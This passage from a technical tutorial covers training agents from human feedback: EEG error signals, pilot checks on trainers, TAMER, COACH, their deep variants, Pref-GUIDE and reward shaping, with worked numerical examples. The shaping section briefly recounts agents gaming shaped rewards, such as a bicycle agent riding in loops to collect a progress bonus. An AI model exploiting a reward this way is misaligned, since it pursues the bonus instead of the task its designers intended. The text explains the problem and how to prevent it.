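*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to use brain activity as feedback. Many rely on the *error-related potential*, a change in voltage after someone makes or sees a mistake. It has a negative peak roughly 80 to 300 milliseconds after the mistake and a positive peak at roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) records it through electrodes on the scalp. A program then filters out unrelated frequencies, cuts the recording into short windows and estimates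 the probability that each contains an error response. This is difficult because other brain activity overlaps with the response. The clear curve in Poole and Lee's illustration averages 185 trials, but a robot's feedback has to come from a single trial.

Even a fairly accurate decoder can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it classifies 80% of good moves and 80% of bad moves correctly, and the robot makes a mistake in one move out of ten. In 100 moves, the decoder will correctly flag 8 of the 10 mistakes and wrongly flag 18 of the 90 good moves.

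In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used EEG to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down without hitting four obstacles. They used a public dataset of 12 people watching a robot and, for each person, trained a decoder on the other 11. Its accuracy was typically between 70% and 90%. The arm received a small set of task rewards, for success and for avoiding collisions, plus a weighted bonus of 1 − p, where p was the decoder's estimated probability of an error response.

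Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the EEG bonus and in none with the task rewards alone. It succeeded in 54% when the researchers replaced the bonus with detailed programmed rewards for staying near an ideal path.

But nobody watched this arm; the researchers replayed brain signals from the older dataset, and the paper does not explain how they matched a recording to each of the arm's moves. The experiment suggests that an arm can learn from noisy evaluations, but it did not test whether a person could train one by watching it.

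The right weight for the signal is also uncertain. Kim, Shin and Lee got the best results with the highest of three weights, 0.7. In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used 0.5 − p, so that a likely error lowered the arm's reward. The success rate rose from 22% without EEG to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5. The results varied widely between runs, but a designer cannot simply copy a weight from one setup to another.

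### Consent

Brain responses are harder for a trainer to withhold than button presses. Poole and Lee note that these responses are largely unconscious and could reveal feelings or even beliefs, and that researchers already use EEG to estimate attention, fatigue and frustration. A consent form should list what the system will infer as well as what it will record. It should also list who can reuse the recordings, since data from people watching one robot can later be used to train another.

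At the museum, every participant signed a form allowing the researchers to record and use their data, and children needed a parent's consent. Li and colleagues discarded the data of five participants who lacked it. Participants could leave at any time, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards. The debriefing was important because some had wrongly believed that their faces were training the agent.

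### When to mix kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of human feedback in ten simulated environments: ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, descriptions and preferences between descriptions. A description gives a score to a whole group of similar situations and actions. A program generated all the feedback from the known task reward and from expert agents.

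Descriptions and preferences between descriptions usually led to the best agents, while comparisons, the usual choice in RLHF, had no general advantage. Descriptions also held up better than ratings and comparisons when the researchers added errors to the feedback, although descriptions would be harder to collect from people.

The researchers then averaged the reward predictions from all six kinds of feedback. This mixture matched the best single kind on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but did no better than the average single kind on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. In preliminary tests, a few selected kinds worked better together than all six.

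Mixing kinds of feedback is most likely to help when they go wrong in different ways. The simulated errors were random, but a person who misunderstands the task will probably get both the score and the correction wrong. A designer should test each kind alone first, and keep a mixture only if it trains a better agent than the best single kind.

### A pilot before training

A pilot can catch many of these problems before they affect the agent. The designer chooses 40 short clips, half showing right moves and half showing wrong ones. The trainer judges every clip as good or bad, then judges the same clips again in a different order without being told they are repeats. The second time, the trainer may also stay silent. At the pace of Yu and colleagues' workers, this takes about 12 minutes. The designer then runs a short live session with learning switched off to see how the trainer copes with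 a moving agent.

The limits below are rules of thumb, not tested standards.

| What to measure | Reading that should stop the start of training | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the first pass | Fewer than 26 out of 40 (a guesser reaches 26 about 4% of the time) | Explain the task again, or find another trainer |
| Same answer on both passes | No more agreement than after randomly shuffling the second set of answers | Use simpler clips or fewer scale points |
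| Praise for wrong moves | More than half of them | Add an encouragement button and repeat the pilot |
| Silence on right and wrong moves | About equal, if the algorithm treats silence as "good" or "bad" | Treat silence as missing |
| Reaction time in the live session | Usually longer than one of the agent's steps | Slow the agent down, or correct for the delay |
| Accuracy and amount of feedback over the live session | A clear fall towards the end | Shorten the sessions |
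| Accuracy of a face or EEG decoder on a new person, watching live | No better than guessing on either right or wrong moves | Go back to buttons |

The shuffling matters because a trainer who answers without looking, and says "good" 70% of the time, will still give the same answer twice 58% of the time. Anyone who collects scores can run the same checks after converting the scores to positive and negative labels.

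Feedback can pass each check separately and still not be good enough to learn from. Bignold and colleagues suggest building simulated trainers from the measured behaviour of real ones. A designer can give a simulated trainer the error and silence rates from the pilot, have it train one agent in simulation, and train a second agent on random feedback. If the first agent does no better than the second, training with real people should not start.

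## Training from praise and criticism alone

Once a trainer has passed the pilot, the designer needs an algorithm that turns button presses into a policy. The two best-known methods for doing this without a task reward are TAMER and COACH. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's evaluation of each action, while COACH uses each press directly to make recent actions more or less probable. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot learning, still introduces learning from evaluation through these two methods.

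### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, assume that the trainer's evaluation already takes an action's long-term effects into account. The agent therefore only has to learn to predict the evaluation from examples, which is ordinary supervised learning. It repeats four steps:

1. It observes the state s and predicts the trainer's evaluation, written Ĥ(s,a), for every action a that it could take.
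2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. When a press arrives, it works out which recent actions the press could refer to and gives each a share of the credit.
4. It compares the press with the credit-weighted average of its predictions for those actions, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

If no press arrives, the agent skips the last two steps, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left.

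In the original version, the model is a linear regression. Its prediction is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state and action. After a press with value h, each weight changes by a step size times the error (h minus the prediction) times its feature. The predictions only have to put the actions in the right order, even if they don't match the trainer's numbers exactly.

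TAMER also doesn't need to try actions at random, as long as the trainer criticises bad ones. Suppose the coffee robot predicts +0.2 for crossing the rug and +0.1 for turning left. It will keep crossing the rug until enough "bad" presses push that prediction below +0.1, and then it will turn left into the corridor. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the corridor and is content with the rug. Knox and Stone recommend adding some exploration in such cases.

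Since the agent looks no further than the next evaluation, it has nothing to gain from a positive reward cycle.

### Sharing out a late press

In a slow task, it is obvious which action a press refers to, but in a fast one the agent may take several more actions before the trainer presses. Knox and Stone deal with this by assuming a probability distribution for the trainer's delay. They credit each action with the probability that the trainer was reacting to something that happened during it. If the action began t₂ seconds before the press and ended t₁ seconds before it, the credit is the area under the delay distribution between t₁ and t₂.

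Suppose the robot acts every 0.2 seconds, and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A press arrives just as an action ends.

| When the action took place | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 seconds before the press | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 seconds before | 1/3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 seconds before | 1/3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 seconds before | 1/3 |
| Earlier | 0 |

If the press had arrived halfway through an action, four actions would have shared the credit, with shares of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6.

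Suppose the model predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for the three actions, and the trainer's press is worth +1. The weighted average is 0.3, so the error is 0.7. With a step size of 0.3 and a separate weight for each action, every prediction rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.07. The trainer probably meant to praise only one of the three actions, so the other two were credited by mistake. Unless the same actions always occur together, this should even out over many presses, because the action the trainer likes will fall inside the window more reliably than its neighbours.

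The width of the window is a guess, though it doesn't always matter much. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which adds evaluations to learning from recorded demonstrations, compares windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds on one task. The agent succeeded 69%, 71% and 76% of the time, but the standard deviations were around 45 percentage points, so the differences could easily be noise.

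### TAMER in Tetris and on the hill

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, five with a background in AI and four with none in computer science. The agent chose where each falling piece should land, which left the trainer enough time to judge every choice. Its features described how a placement changed the board, for example by raising a column or leaving a hole. Knox and Stone compared TAMER's results with published results for algorithms that learned without a human trainer.

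| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was far ahead of the other methods after three games, but its final performance was thousands of times worse than that of the best ones. Its trainers had also practised on two earlier agents. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent couldn't get any better. Knox and Stone think its peak was probably low because it adjusted its model a little after each piece of feedback, always with the same step size. Other algorithms that learn in small steps have also struggled with Tetris. They also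 suggest that a linear function of these features might be able to describe an excellent policy but not quite predict a person's evaluations.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on the hill-climbing car problem, where the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. They compared agents trained by 19 people with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learned from the task reward. They tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) to do well over 3 runs and another to do well over 20. TAMER beat the first version throughout and the second for the first five runs, after which it was about level with the second version. The agents of the five best trainers stayed ahead of both versions, while those of the five worst fell somewhat behind the second version.

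These results support using TAMER to get a decent policy quickly when failures have serious consequences. If failures matter little and a programmer can write down the reward, an algorithm that learns without a human trainer may well end up with a better policy.

### Deep TAMER

Someone has to choose good features for a linear model, which is hard when the agent sees only images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The network's input was the last two game images, or 51,200 numbers. A person can't give enough feedback in 15 minutes to train a large network from scratch, so the paper introduced three changes.

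The first was to train part of the network before the person gave any feedback. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. They trained it on images of random play to compress each state to 100 numbers. They then froze it and used the feedback to train only a small network on top.

They also stored every press in a replay buffer, with the actions it might refer to. The agent learned from each new press immediately and from a random sample of old ones every 10 steps. People gave feedback about once every 25 steps, so most of the learning came from presses the agent had already seen.

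Finally, Deep TAMER calculates the error differently. Original TAMER compares the press with an average of the predictions for several actions, whereas Deep TAMER compares it with each action's prediction separately and weights each error by the action's credit. In the example above, predictions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 would rise by 0.04, 0.07 and 0.10 with the same step size, because each moves towards +1 independently. In original TAMER, predictions of 3, 0 and 0 would give zero error, because they also average to 1.

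Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the images, and neither did two deep reinforcement learning algorithms in the same 15 minutes. Even after days of training, such algorithms had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270.

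Bowling suits this kind of training because only a few choices matter in each throw and a trainer can see how many pins fell. But the delay distribution was important because trainers tended to wait for the pins, and usually gave feedback 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues got good results by assuming that any delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds was equally likely, which gives more than half of the credit to actions at least 2 seconds old. A curve from earlier TAMER work, which peaks at about 0.3 seconds, gives those actions less than 1%, and the agents that used it did worse. A designer should therefore measure the delay in the task itself, because reaction-time studies don't account for trainers waiting to see what happens.

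### The same step, praised and punished

TAMER's regression works best if a trainer's evaluation of an action stays roughly constant. Knox and Stone suspected that it doesn't, and chose models that could adapt as the evaluation changed. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this suspicion directly.

They asked online workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Some participants had a "bad" dog, which walked straight through the green, some had an "alright" dog, which took a needlessly long way round, and some had a "good" dog, which took the shortest permitted path. The researchers told each participant which kind they had and showed them examples. In the first two rounds, each dog behaved according to its label. In the third, every dog took the long way round.

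Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to +50. The table shows their ratings of the first step in the third round, which was the same for every dog.

| Dog's behaviour until then | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Mediocre ("alright") | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01). People judged the step against what the dog had been doing, which is called policy-dependent feedback.

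MacGlashan and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback resembles the advantage. The ratings differed in the direction the advantage predicts, but their sizes don't match it. A mediocre dog that takes its usual route is doing exactly as well as its policy, so the advantage is zero, yet people gave it the lowest ratings. The good dog should have received the lowest ratings, because its behaviour had just got worse. Perhaps people were annoyed that the mediocre dog hadn't improved. The experiment shows that earlier behaviour can change praise into criticism, but not that people estimate advantages accurately.

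### Deriving COACH

COACH is an *actor-critic* algorithm. Such algorithms have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer. (COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, also abbreviated COACH, is a different method.)

Let θ be the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and let ρ be the discounted reward the policy can expect. To improve the policy, the algorithm moves θ in the direction that raises ρ fastest, which is the gradient ∇ρ. A standard result gives this direction as

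∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) × Q(s,a)

Here d(s) reflects how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted, and the second sum runs over the actions. The agent can't compute these sums, because it doesn't know Q. But if it simply follows its policy, it will visit the states and take the actions in the right proportions, so it can make a small update after each action:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

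α is the learning rate, and f is any signal whose average is Q(s,a). Dividing by π(a|s) prevents frequent actions from gaining an edge just because the agent takes them often.

The signal can also be Q(s,a) minus any number that is the same for every action in the state. The effect of this shared number cancels out on average, because the action probabilities add up to 1 and raising some lowers others. If that number is V(s), the signal is the advantage. COACH uses the trainer's feedback as the signal.

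Suppose an agent can take three actions in a state, with values of 0, 5 and 10 regardless of its policy in that state. Each action's advantage still depends on which one the agent usually takes.

| The agent's habit | V(s) | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Each equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Nearly always the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

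The middle action has an advantage of +5 under a bad policy and −5 under a good one. A trainer can therefore praise an action when it improves on a bad policy and criticise the same action once the policy is better. MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy "policy shaping", which is also the name of an unrelated algorithm. Once the agent reliably takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero and the trainer can stop praising it. In COACH, silence counts as zero feedback and leaves the policy unchanged.

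Suppose the coffee robot turns left half the time, its policy has one adjustable preference for each direction, and the learning rate is 0.4. Pressing "good" once after a left turn raises the probability of turning left from 0.50 to about 0.60. If the robot already turns left nine times in ten, the same press raises the probability only from 0.90 to about 0.91.

### When COACH converges

COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the trainer's average feedback equals Q(s,a) minus a number that does not depend on the action. Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s under the agent's *current* policy. The agent must also sample its actions from that policy, and the learning rate must shrink suitably over time, as in similar methods.

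A trainer who adds the same amount of encouragement to every action therefore does no harm on average, because the extra amount cancels out. With only a few button presses, though, the extra encouragement may still strengthen whatever the agent happened to do.

But no trainer can meet the condition exactly. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this would require seeing the agent's policy directly, while real trainers have to estimate it from what the agent does. They also found ratings that didn't match the advantage in their own experiment. A button that sends only +1 or −1 also loses the size of the advantage. Bahrpeyma credits COACH with a proof of local convergence and lists no comparable guarantee for TAMER or Deep TAMER, but the proof assumes an ideal trainer.

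### Delay and eligibility traces

COACH handles late feedback more simply than TAMER does. It assumes a fixed delay and applies each piece of feedback to what the agent was doing that many steps earlier. On a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, MacGlashan and colleagues set the delay to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds.

A trainer may also want to praise a whole sequence. COACH therefore keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions. At every step, the algorithm multiplies the old trace e by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds the direction that would make the latest action (after the delay) more probable:

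e ← λe + ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

When a press arrives, θ changes by α × f × e. With 33-millisecond steps, an action's share of the credit takes about 0.45 seconds to halve when λ is 0.95, and nearly four minutes when λ is 0.9999.

The trainer can choose between traces. In the robot study, +1 and −1 used the short trace and a +4 button used the long one. Pressing +4 at the end of a two-minute session praises the whole session, because the first action gets about 70% as much credit as the last.

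### Five behaviours on a real robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could drive forward or back, turn either way, or do nothing. The trainer, one of the co-authors, taught it five behaviours using a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- following the ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
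- hiding from the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- driving to the cylinder.

COACH learned each of them in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result. For the last one, the trainer used a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. The trainer pressed +4 once to reinforce the whole journey, and afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

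TAMER learned the first three behaviours but neither of the last two, which combined parts that the trainer had taught separately. It kept forgetting what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and it had no way to reinforce a long sequence.

The researchers reproduced the forgetting in a simpler test. They taught a robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses that the program added together. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. After the trainer rewarded this with a single press, the robot drove forward.

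As an example of this *unlearning*, suppose the rapid presses have raised the prediction for staying to 5, while the prediction for moving forward is 3. The robot stays, and the trainer presses "good" once. TAMER treats this +1 as a new measurement of how good staying is. With a step size of 0.6, the prediction for staying falls to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, which is below 3, so the robot moves forward. A smaller step size only delays the problem. At 0.1, the robot moves forward after the seventh "good". In COACH, any positive press makes staying more probable, whatever the trainer pressed before.

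TAMER can therefore handle some policy-dependent feedback. If a trainer first praises a clumsy action and later criticises it, the model follows the latest feedback, which is the right feedback for an improved agent. Problems arise when correct actions earn less praise as they become routine. A designer can prevent much of this by recording each burst of presses as a single +1 or −1, so that weaker praise isn't recorded as a lower score. However, the trainer can then no longer show that some actions matter more than others.

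The robot study demonstrates COACH but doesn't compare it fairly with TAMER. Its only trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately gave tapering feedback, which COACH can use and TAMER can't. The study reported no success rates. Hand-made features that picked out the colours of the ball and the cylinder made the task easier for both methods.

### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapts COACH to learn from raw images in the video game Minecraft. The resulting algorithm, Deep COACH, begins with a frozen autoencoder and replays old feedback, as Deep TAMER does. Each item in its replay buffer is a window of up to ten steps that ends when the trainer gives feedback.

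Replayed actions come from an older policy, so Deep COACH weights each one by its current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. An action whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 counts for a fifth as much. But this ratio doesn't correct outdated feedback. If the trainer praised a middling action when the agent was performing badly, the +1 stays in the buffer after the agent improves, even though the trainer would then criticise that action.

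The researchers also had to stop the policy from getting stuck. In the original COACH, the probability of one action sometimes rose so high that no amount of criticism could change the policy. One reason may be that criticism has little effect on probabilities close to 1. In the coffee robot example, with a learning rate of 0.4, one "bad" cuts a probability of 0.51 to about 0.41 but hardly changes a probability of 0.99. Deep COACH therefore adds a strong pull towards equal probabilities and always takes the most probable action. The agent then chooses an action with a probability of 0.51 as consistently as one with a probability of 0.99, and a single "bad" can still change its choice. The convergence result no longer applies, because the agent doesn't choose at random. Arumugam and colleagues accepted this because trainers found random behaviour hard to judge.

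Two of the authors trained the agents on two tasks. Deep COACH learned both with fewer than 100 presses and 10 to 15 minutes of training. In the first task, the agent had to find a gold block in a room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both reached it consistently after a few runs, but Deep TAMER needed many more presses before its behaviour visibly changed. Original COACH still failed in some runs.

The second task was to keep walking clockwise round the edge of the room. Deep COACH did this apart from brief lapses. Deep TAMER kept stopping, and in some trials it lost what it had learned and never recovered. It also got stuck alternating between left and right turns, because the credit windows of successive presses overlapped and both turns received credit meant for one. The researchers ran only five trials of the first task and three of the second, and they left a comparison with ordinary trainers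 to future work.

### Scores that drift

More recent work has tested larger groups of ordinary people and changed what the agent learns from their scores. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the tasks or algorithms. Each person gave a continuous score by moving a mouse over a scale instead of pressing buttons. Because there was a score at every moment, the researchers didn't need credit windows and could shift all the scores back by a fixed delay, 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in two maze games. GUIDE treats the score as a reward and adds it to the task reward. It also trains a model of the person's scores, which replaces the person after ten minutes.

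In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 50% higher than Deep TAMER's, in a version adapted to continuous actions. The Deep TAMER agents had no task reward, so this gap doesn't show that GUIDE uses feedback better. All the methods scored about the same at Bowling, so the gap in the mazes does suggest that success at Bowling is a poor predictor of success at harder games.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked more closely at these 50 people's scores and found that nearly identical behaviour often received very different scores at different times. They attribute this to people rewarding any exploration at first and later expecting the agent to head for the goal. Fatigue or lapses of attention could produce the same pattern.

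Their method, Pref-GUIDE, keeps the order of the scores and discards their absolute level. It takes the ten scores from each five-second window and compares every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, it counts them as a tie. It then fits a reward model r in which the probability that behaviour A beats behaviour B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

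An invented example shows why this helps. Early in training, a person gives exploring +0.6 and standing still +0.2. Later the same person, now stricter, gives walking to the treasure +0.1 and exploring −0.3. A regression that averages the scores rates standing still at 0.2, exploring at 0.15 and walking to the treasure at 0.1, the reverse of the correct order. The comparisons within each period correctly put exploring above standing still and walking to the treasure above exploring.

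Ji and Chen used these reward models only after the person had left. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, agents did better with Pref-GUIDE than with GUIDE's regression in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, agents did slightly worse with Pref-GUIDE in one maze game. The researchers then combined the votes of all 50 reward models on each comparison and trained a new model on them. This version did best in all three games, and in both maze games it beat a detailed reward that experts had written. It needs many trainers for the same task, which a person teaching a robot at home won't have.

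Pref-GUIDE replaces the regression step in TAMER-like methods and is the most useful recent change for a designer whose trainers give scores. It doesn't replace COACH, which uses the trainer's changing standards instead of removing their effect.

### Changing the trainer or the unit of feedback

Another option is to teach people to give the feedback that the algorithm expects. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes an interface that shows the ideal reward as a bar beside the trainer's own. The exercises start simple and build up to random situations. This method requires a practice task for which the right rewards are already known, and trainers then have to apply what they learned to a task for which they are not.

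Some recent methods need much less feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), the person gives one graded score at the end of each run, and the algorithm has to work out which actions deserved it. Under mild assumptions, the average shortfall per run compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. The experiments used small grid worlds. A single final score suits trainers who can judge only the finished result, but it gives up TAMER's main advantage, which is that feedback given within seconds narrows the credit to a few actions.

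The same problem arises for language models that hold long conversations. If the only training signal is whether the task succeeded, a useful question and a mistake in the same conversation receive equal credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) adds credit based on the user's next reply and assigns it to everything the agent did since the user's previous message. This method doesn't need to estimate a reaction delay, because the user's messages mark where the credited actions start and end. The user in these experiments was a model. The agent also reads the replies, so they act on its environment as well as providing feedback.

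### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on whether the trainer's feedback on repeated moves changes as the agent improves.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Evaluations stay steady, and a few good features describe the task | TAMER |
| Evaluations stay steady, the agent sees images, and the trainer can give hundreds of presses | Deep TAMER |
| Praise tapers off as the agent improves, and a few good features describe the task | COACH |
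| Praise tapers off, the agent sees images, and the trainer can give only about a hundred presses | Deep COACH |
| Several people give continuous scores, and training must go on after they leave | Comparisons within short windows, with voting, as in Pref-GUIDE |

TAMER has an advantage when feedback has already been recorded, because its model can learn from evaluations of any policy, including another agent's. COACH's convergence result depends on feedback about the agent's current policy, so the trainer has to be there while the agent learns.

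There is little evidence on whether COACH or TAMER works better for ordinary trainers, because the people who trained the COACH agents in these studies had also helped design the methods. If the trainer has time, it is worth training an agent on a short version of the task with each method. The designer should then press "good" a few more times when the finished agent does something it already does well, and check that it keeps doing it.

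## Combining human feedback with a programmed reward

An agent that runs TAMER or COACH stops learning when its trainer stops giving feedback. It can keep learning from a task reward when nobody is watching, but this can be slow. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that OpenAI Five went through 180 years of play per day of training to learn the video game Dota 2. The coffee robot gets its +10 or −10 only at the end of a run, whereas a trainer can praise the turn into the corridor as it happens. A trainer may also object to things the programmer forgot to score, such as brushing past people.

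These two uses of feedback need different designs. If the task reward is correct but slow to learn from, feedback should speed up learning and then lose its influence, so that the trainer's mistakes have no lasting effect. If the task reward leaves something out, the feedback has to keep its influence, or the robot will go back to brushing past people. Most of the methods below assume that the task reward is correct.

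In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) trained agents with TAMER and then let them learn from the task reward (the "MDP reward" of the title). The combinations they recommend beat both TAMER alone and reinforcement learning alone, in final performance and over the whole of learning. In their later paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, the agent learns from both signals at once.

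### Four places to put the feedback

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues) compares four ways of combining human feedback with a programmed reward. In the formulas, H(s,a) is the feedback stored for an action, positive for "right" and negative for "wrong". B(s,a) is the weight on that feedback. It rises each time the trainer labels the action and falls slightly at every other step.

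- *Reward shaping* adds the feedback to the reward: R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + B(s,a) × H(s,a).
- *Action biasing* adds it to the action values, but only at the moment of choice. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + B(s,a) × H(s,a).
- *Control sharing* sometimes lets the feedback choose. With probability B(s,a), capped at 1, the agent takes the action with the best feedback, and otherwise it follows its own policy.
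- *Policy shaping* reads the feedback as labels and multiplies the agent's own probability for each action by a probability worked out from them: π ∝ π_R × π_F.

| Method | If the feedback is wrong | If the trainer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The best policy can change | Old bonuses distort the action values until new experience replaces them |
| Action biasing | The agent chooses worse actions while the weight lasts | The weight decays, and the agent acts on what the task reward taught it |
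| Control sharing | As above, and the agent ignores its own experience whenever the feedback is in control | As above |
| Policy shaping | Each wrong label shifts the odds by a fixed factor | The labels stay, and the agent's own experience has to outweigh them |

Action biasing and control sharing preserve the optimal policy only if the agent can learn the value of good actions while taking bad ones. The agent therefore needs an algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another. It also still has to try the actions that the trainer dislikes. Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining human feedback with reward, and Griffith and colleagues report that action biasing and control sharing consistently worked best.

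### When an added reward is harmless

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so turning left is worth 9 to the coffee robot and crossing the rug is worth 6. If an impatient trainer praises every crossing and the program adds 4 to the reward each time, crossing the rug becomes worth 10, and even a robot that learns perfectly will keep spilling one cup in five. Behboudian and colleagues describe a similar failure from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop to collect the bonus for making progress.

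Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of bonus avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pays the agent for the change in potential:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the corridor has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0. Turning left immediately adds a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving the corridor then subtracts 5, which is worth 4.5 when discounted by one step. This cancels the early bonus, so turning left is still worth 9 and crossing the rug is still worth 6. In general, the bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it cannot change how the actions rank. Bahrpeyma notes that in tasks that end, the final states need a potential of zero.

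A bonus that depends only on the states before and after a move is safe in every environment only if it is potential-based. Raw human feedback rarely takes this form. Without discounting, potential-based bonuses add up to zero around any loop and to the same total along any two routes between the same states. Cederborg and colleagues observe that a trainer would have to keep track of an enormous amount of information to achieve this. When Ho and colleagues had people train virtual dogs, nearly all of them gave net praise to a loop. Adding praise to the reward can also count the same outcome twice. If a trainer praises the left turn because it leads safely to the desk, the praise already includes the value of the delivery, which the reward then counts again.

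In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having the agent learn a potential from arbitrary advice during training. They claimed that the optimal policy would not change if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. The bonuses shift each action's value by its current potential, which is no longer zero and differs between actions, so they can change how the actions rank. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning.

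Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) leaves the task reward unchanged. The agent learns one value function, Q, from the task reward and another, Φ, from the advice. It takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ξΦ(s,a), where the weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training. In experiments, agents learned faster with useful advice and still reached the optimal policy after misleading advice. If the advice is human praise and Φ adds up future praise, a cycle of actions that earns net positive praise can still mislead the agent early in training. Setting the discount factor for Φ to 0 prevents this.

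### Policy shaping and the Advise algorithm

Advise, Griffith and colleagues' algorithm for policy shaping, assumes that the trainer knows the right action but that some labels are wrong. The *consistency*, C, is the probability that a label is correct. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and below 0.5 they are wrong more often than right.

For each action in a state, the agent counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones to get Δ(a). If only one action is right, the probability that it is a follows from Bayes' rule:

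π_F(a|s) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^S(a)

S(a) is the sum of the net counts for all the other actions in that state. Only the net counts matter, so five "right" labels and three "wrong" ones have the same effect as two "right" labels.

Suppose C is 0.8, the coffee robot has two net "right" labels for turning left, and it has none for going straight.

1. Left scores 0.8² × 0.2⁰ = 0.64, and straight scores 0.8⁰ × 0.2² = 0.04.
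2. Dividing by the total of 0.68 gives π_F, which is 0.94 for left and 0.06 for straight.
3. From its own experience, the robot would turn left with probability 0.3. Multiplying the two policies gives 0.3 × 0.941 = 0.282 for left and 0.7 × 0.059 = 0.041 for straight.
4. Dividing by the total again, the robot turns left with probability 0.87.

Each net label multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here. Two labels therefore favour left by 16 to 1, which outweighs the robot's own 7 to 3 preference for straight.

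The result depends on the assumption that only one action is right. If several could be, Griffith and colleagues score each action separately:

P(a is right) = C^Δ(a) / (C^Δ(a) + (1 − C)^Δ(a))

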